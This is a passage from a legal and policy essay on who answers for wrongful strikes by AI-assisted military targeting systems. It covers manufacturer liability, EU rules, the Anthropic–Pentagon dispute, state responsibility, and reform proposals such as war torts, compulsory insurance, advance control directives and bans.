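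Short filing deadlines and long, expensive lawsuits also favour the company. Many states allow only two or three years to file a claim, though some pause the limit while a victim could not have discovered the cause. Nine months after the Minab strike, more than a third of a two-year limit, the Pentagon has still not published its report. The CACI case took 18 years and left the former prisoners with nothing, even though a specialised legal organisation supported them.

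### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the EU market after that date. It has no general exception for military products, so a person injured by a defective drone can in principle claim under it without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

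Several of its rules would help the van family. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, can be liable alongside the maker of the drone. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the drone's overall design or the drone maker's instructions.

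Official approval protects a manufacturer less under the directive than under *Boyle*. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. An army's contract is not a law, so a company that built the one-picture screen because the army asked for it would probably remain liable.

The directive covers only products supplied or first used in the EU, so a drone that a European company sells directly to an army elsewhere may fall outside it. European courts can usually hear a claim against a company based in their country wherever the harm occurred, but they may have to apply the law of the place where the strike happened. Military secrecy could also frustrate an order to disclose evidence.

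The EU's AI Act does not help the family, because it excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion matters when human control is only nominal, because the Act requires makers of high-risk civilian systems, such as those that recommend whom to hire, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Under the Product Liability Directive, breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. The oversight rule does not apply to a system that recommends bombing targets, so the family could not use a breach of it to invoke that presumption.

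### Prosecuting the company itself

The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, not companies. Some countries do prosecute companies for international crimes. In 2024, France's highest court let a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity stand against the cement maker Lafarge over its payments to armed groups in Syria. That case is very different from one against a weapons company whose software makes errors the company did not intend.

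Fraud is a more realistic charge. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The regulator had certified the aircraft, but Boeing was still charged because it had allegedly withheld information from the regulator. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2025 under a new settlement. The makers of the van system could face a similar accusation for hiding their test. However, such a case treats the government as the main victim, and any fine normally goes to it rather than to the bereaved.

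### Limits on use and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also try to limit its liability by restricting what customers do with the product, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that such restrictions may give it little control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the company's terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

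In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. When Anthropic still refused, he used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence work.

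The courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military tasks. In its view, the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

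Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, but no decision on the request was public in early December.

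Neither case concerns compensation for anyone harmed by a weapon, so the effect of limits on use on liability has to be worked out from ordinary principles. If an army breaks a contractual limit, the supplier can argue that it never sold the product for that purpose. This argument is useful but incomplete, since a supplier may be able to foresee a forbidden use even if it cannot see or stop it.

Anthropic's warning that its model was unreliable for autonomous warfare may protect it from liability more than its restriction does. If the company had dropped the restriction, Amodei's emails would still have shown that officials knew about the unreliability, which would help it meet the duty to disclose under *Boyle*. A general warning would not, however, cover a specific danger that the supplier knew about but did not disclose, such as a 30 per cent error rate for vans.

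An "any lawful use" clause does not shift all liability to the government. If a victim argued that the supplier should have prohibited targeting, the supplier could answer that the government had insisted on allowing it, which is the kind of conflict that *Boyle* covers. But if the complaint is that the model mistakes vans for military vehicles, the clause does not help the supplier, because it permits uses but does not specify how the model should work. A general-purpose model sold to many customers also resembles a stock product, to which the *Boyle* defence generally does not apply. A version built for the government could qualify only if officials had approved its relevant features in enough detail.

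Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not have covered the van system in any case, because a person had to approve the software's recommendations. The supplier could argue that the system was autonomous in practice, because an operator with 20 seconds and one picture could not give meaningful approval. To win, the supplier would need a contract that defined human control by the operator's time, information and power to refuse.

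## State responsibility and proposals for closing the gaps

The operator who approved the strike on the van probably committed no crime, so there may be no subordinate's crime for which to hold the commander responsible. The family could sue the manufacturer, but the case would be long and uncertain. The state whose army used the drone has the weakest grounds for avoiding responsibility, because a state can be responsible even if nobody is convicted.

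### Why the state answers for the strike

International law treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. This rule appears in Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, and courts generally accept it as binding custom. Soldiers are organs of the state even when they exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces. An autonomous drone is their equipment, so a court can attribute its use to the state without deciding whether a machine can break the law.

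Boutin identifies a difficulty with operators who have too little control over their own conduct, but argues that Article 4 can still cover systems under human supervision. When weapons are more independent, a claimant can rely on officials' earlier decisions. Officials bought the van system, certified it, set the pace of work and sent it into the conflict, all of which is state conduct. The operator's nominal control is therefore no defence for the state, although it helps the operator in a criminal court.

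A state could try to excuse a software error as *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to obey the law. The excuse fails if the state accepted the risk or helped to create the situation. An army that fielded software knowing that 5 per cent of its recommendations were wrong had accepted the risk of error.

In 2022 the UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed that every internationally wrongful act by a state involving lethal autonomous weapons entails that state's responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

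### Which violations require fault

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent or carelessness, so whether a claimant must prove either depends on the rule that the state broke.

| Rule | What a breach requires | The van strike |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a particular weapon | Use of the weapon | No such ban applies |
| Duty to review new weapons | Failure to carry out the review | A breach only if the state is bound and did no proper review |
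| Precautions in attack | Failure to do what was feasible | The family's best argument |
| Proportionality | Civilian harm that a reasonable commander would have expected to be excessive | Weak, because nobody expected civilians in the van |
| Distinction | An attack directed at civilians; lawyers dispute whether an honest, reasonable mistake is a breach | Uncertain |
| Genocide | Intent to destroy a protected group | Does not apply |

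The duty of precautions resembles a rule against carelessness, but it applies to the army as a whole. The operator may have done everything possible in 20 seconds, but the army could have given the operator more time and a second picture. It would struggle to argue that this was not feasible, because 80 minutes of the shift went unused.

Repeated errors strengthen the case for state responsibility. An army can hardly describe the misidentification of a van as an isolated mistake if its system has already made the same error ten times. *Because We Take Our Values to War* notes that AI mistakes often follow patterns in the training data or the design, and raises the question of whether the legal scholar Oona Hathaway's arguments about responsibility for mistakes in war apply to them.

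Some duties arise before any attack. In Boutin's view, a state must design and train its algorithms in line with humanitarian law.

### What the state owes, and why families seldom receive it

A state that breaks international law must stop the violation and make full reparation. Where it can't restore what it destroyed, it owes compensation, and it may also owe an acknowledgement or apology. If circumstances require it, it must also offer guarantees that the violation will not happen again. For the van system, that could mean a new screen or an end to strikes on vans.

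Traditionally, the state owes this to another state and not to the victims. The family's government would have to pursue the claim, and that government may be weak, hostile to the family or unwilling to reopen a dispute. In a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo started in 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda in 2022 to pay $325 million for unlawful conduct during a war there, including $225 million for harm to people. The award went to the Congolese government.

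The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Iran's case over the Vincennes relied on aviation treaties, which would not cover the school in Minab, and on a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States, which withdrew from it in 2019.

State immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's official acts, usually blocks families from suing a foreign state in their own courts. Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany for massacres and forced labour during the Second World War. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that this violated Germany's immunity, even though the crimes were grave and nobody disputed them. The judges stressed that immunity did not erase Germany's responsibility, but their ruling still barred the claims in Italian courts.

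The attacking state's courts may also reject victims' claims. In 2009 a German colonel called in an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The strike killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. Germany's highest civil court rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, holding that German law on the liability of officials did not cover military operations abroad. Germany had already paid families about $5,000 each without accepting liability.

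Such voluntary payments are often all that victims receive, and the paying state decides the amount. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Its settlement with Iran over the Vincennes averaged $249,000 for each Iranian killed, roughly forty times as much, but in that case the United States faced a claim before an international court.

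### What the expert group's text requires

The GGE on LAWS devoted the last part of its December 2025 draft to responsibility and accountability. Its main provisions were that:

- states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible throughout a weapon's life, because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine;
- states must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command;
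- states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do; and
- states must suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may have broken humanitarian law.

The draft used "must" for investigations but only "should" for interfaces. An army that kept the one-picture screen would therefore have ignored a recommendation, although it might still have broken the existing duty to take precautions. The investigations were internal, and the draft did not require armies to publish the results or tell the victims' families. It contained nothing on compensation.

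When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he confirmed that it contained measures on responsibility and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. The clauses on interfaces and training probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch did not list them among the losses. The duty to investigate may have become weaker. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said he had reworded two paragraphs near the end of the draft to reflect different national obligations and cut one to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Judging by their position, these were probably the paragraphs on suppressing violations and investigating incidents.

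The chair also deleted the paragraph most relevant to manufacturers. Under its December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

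Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group in March, welcomed the measures on interfaces and training but argued that real accountability is possible only under meaningful human control. Panama similarly said in a September debate, transcribed by the United Nations, that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Human control is necessary to establish an individual's guilt, but the state answers for the van strike even if no individual had meaningful control.

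### Whether existing law is enough

Russia sees no need for new restrictions and argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. The argument has some force, because a claimant can attribute the van strike to the state without a new rule, and the duty of precautions already prohibits a workload that makes checking impossible. A new treaty might add little if states ignored it as they ignore the present law.

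But existing law does not place the same duties on every state. In a meeting transcribed by the United Nations before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said that each "must" in the text applied to a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not accept that the wording reflected customary law binding on all states. It also said that the report did not require states to share source code or training data, which investigators may need to find out why software misidentified a van.

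Those who think existing law is sufficient also don't explain where the family could enforce it. Even if the state has a clear legal duty to pay, there may be no court that can order it to. The following proposals are meant to fill that gap or to prevent such deaths.

| Proposal | Would it pay the family? | Would it punish a culpable person? | Would it change the design? | How could officials satisfy it on paper? |
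|---|---|---|---|---|
| War torts | Yes, if a body can enforce the claim | No | If payments are large and regular | By recording the dead as fighters |
| Strict liability or insurance for makers | Yes | No | Probably | With a policy that excludes the likely cases |
| Responsibility accepted in advance | No | Only if the signatory is also at fault | If the signatory can refuse | With a signature from someone who has no real choice |
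| Advance control directive | No | It could supply evidence | Yes, if it sets firm limits | With a standard form |
| Records of the operator's view | No, but they would support a claim | They could supply evidence | Indirectly | With logs that omit what matters |
| Ban | No | Only if national law makes a breach a crime | Yes, for weapons it covers | With an approval button |

### War torts

A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state would have to pay even if nobody had committed a war crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts. The van family would have to show a violation, such as a failure to take precautions, under the 2016 proposal but not under the 2022 one.

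The claim would depend on the harm and on who carried out the attack, not on whether the operator had real control. States have accepted a similar rule for space objects. Under a 1972 treaty, the launching state is liable for damage they cause on the ground, even without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada claimed.

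Critics fear that, under a no-fault scheme, a rich army might treat payments for unlawful killings as a routine expense, and a government might pay quickly to avoid an inquiry. Whether this happens would depend on how much the army pays and how often.

Suppose a second picture and the staff to check it cost $2,000 per shift and prevent 4.2 wrongful strikes, each of which would kill two people. At $6,000 per death, the change would save the army money only if it would otherwise have paid for at least about one in 25 of those deaths. At $249,000 per death, the threshold would be about one in 1,000. Only the payment amounts are real, but the example shows that even a high payment per death has no effect if the army never acknowledges the deaths.

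Supporters of compensation can reply to critics that armies already kill civilians by mistake and often pay nothing. Compensation need not replace prosecution, and a treaty could state this explicitly. The treaty could also require the armed service that chose the system to pay from its own budget, since a commander has little reason to care about a bill that the treasury pays.

The larger difficulty is that a state likely to owe compensation has little reason to agree to pay it. The UN made Iraq pay about $52 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council could take the money from its oil revenue. If states did agree, they would have a motive to record dead civilians as fighters to avoid paying, so an independent body would have to decide the claims.

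### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would make a manufacturer pay for wrongful strikes without proof that it was careless. The strongest version would not require proof of a defect either. A law could also require manufacturers to carry insurance, as many countries do for nuclear power stations, so that money would be available even if the company went bankrupt.

Operators approve eight times as many wrongful strikes with the one-picture screen as with two pictures. An insurer who saw those results would charge far more to cover the one-picture system. The manufacturer could no longer avoid paying by pointing out that a person had approved each strike, so it might change the design before anyone died.

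Manufacturers would object that they do not control how the army uses their weapons. The army chooses the targets, the hours and the number of operators, and a company that had warned against 60 recommendations an hour would still have to pay if the army ignored the warning. In that case, a law could let the company recover the money from the state after paying the family, so the family would not have to wait while the two argued.

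A second objection is that the company would add the premium to its price, so taxpayers would pay it in the end. Even then, a safer system would have a lower premium, and an army comparing two bids would see the difference. The US government can also promise to cover a contractor's unusually hazardous risks, but a promise to cover everything would remove the safer system's advantage.

Insurance could also become a façade. Insurers often exclude war, but the policy would have to cover the deaths the system was likely to cause. An insurer that relied on the army's certificate without examining any tests would provide no independent check.

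### A person who accepts responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a volunteer accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. This would give a victim's family someone to ask for an explanation, but it would not compensate them. If the volunteer were a junior officer whose career depended on agreeing, the army would have chosen a scapegoat before the weapon was used.

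The British armed forces offer a more practical model. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the aircraft's safety assessment had become a "tickbox" exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The independent adviser had endorsed the assessment without checking it properly. Britain then introduced "duty holders", named senior officers who are personally accountable for risks to life in military flying and can stop flights if the risks are too high.

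The power to stop use keeps this from being unlimited permission. An officer responsible for the van system could demand to see how many planted errors operators had caught, and refuse to allow its use until they caught more. An officer who signed without asking would be responsible for that failure. However, British duty holders mainly protect aircrews and people near their aircraft, and commanders may accept greater risks to foreign civilians they never meet.

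### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that people make their decisions before the weapon operates, when they have time to think. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do and who is responsible for it.

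The proposal addresses three situations in which real-time supervision works badly: when one person oversees many systems, when a system acts too fast, and when it acts so slowly that its supervisor loses concentration. Before deployment, decision-makers would work with the system in simulations and exercises. There, engineers could slow down a fast cyber defence so that people could examine each decision, or speed up weeks of underwater surveillance. The resulting directive would be an explicit contract that investigators could later use to judge what happened.

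For the van system, officers, lawyers and engineers might replay a shift slowly and find that the software performed well on tanks and badly on vans. Their directive could require live video and two minutes of review for every van, and suspend the system if recommendations arrived faster than operators could check them. Engineers could build this suspension rule into the software, so it would change the system's design.

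Living wills have a mixed record in medicine. In 2004 Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that they had largely failed, partly because people cannot predict what they will want and partly because the documents often do not reach the people making the decisions. War is at least as hard to predict. The analogy is also morally weak, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander who issues a directive accepts risks on behalf of a family who never agreed to them.

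Devitt can reply that deliberating early is better than pretending to deliberate in 20 seconds. A directive could expire after a few days, or when the enemy started using civilian vehicles. But Devitt offers only a method and does not set specific legal and ethical limits, so an army could comply by signing a standard form that authorised "all lawful targets". The directive would be useful only if it excluded some attacks the army might otherwise make.

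### Records of what the operator saw

Besides what the approval log contains, a useful record of the van strike would include the pictures on the screen, how long each was visible, what other evidence was available, which version of the software made the recommendation, and who had set the pace. The Senate's defence bill would require some records of this kind.

Keeping records does not by itself compensate or punish anyone, but the records could help the family prove a failure of precautions and could protect a careful operator whom the army tried to blame.

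Cost is a weak objection to keeping screen recordings. Forty minutes of video, enough for all 120 reviews in the shift, takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at ordinary quality. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since the recordings would reveal to an enemy what the sensors can detect. An army could address this by sealing the recordings and letting an independent investigator with security clearance examine them.

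Keeping good records could also put an honest army at a disadvantage, because it would be harder to prove a case against an army that kept none. A court or claims body could correct this by presuming against a state that failed to produce the required records. That would not help where no court had jurisdiction.

Even a complete recording shows only what was visible, not what the operator noticed. An operator could leave each picture open for two minutes without examining it. If the army also required written reasons, operators could use software to generate 120 plausible paragraphs a shift. The army would still need to test operators with planted errors to find out whether they were checking.

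### Bans

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would cover any such weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them. The UN human rights office raised a similar concern about armed groups and criminals before the November conference, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

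This ban would not have saved the family, because the software was searching for a vehicle. If the officers' account is right, it would not have covered Lavender either, because that system rated people while others gave the approval and carried out the attack. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would exclude vans, but it might not apply to the van system because of the approval button.

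Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. This proposal addresses the problem more directly, provided that the treaty defines control by what operators can do. The van system's certificate would satisfy a treaty that required only human approval. A treaty could instead require evidence that operators, at their normal workload, catch a set share of planted errors, and apply the same requirement to software that recommends targets.

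Opponents of a ban say it would bind only the states that joined, and might deprive them of weapons more accurate than soldiers. Supporters can cite the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined it, and most have kept to it even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But opponents can point out that by early 2026 five countries bordering Russia had left because they wanted mines for their own defence.

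The accuracy argument is stronger for tanks than for people or vans, and depends on test results that few governments publish. For the van system, the expert group's wording on human control will matter as much as the legal form it recommends. If a binding treaty accepted an approval button as proof of control, the operator would still have 20 seconds to decide.
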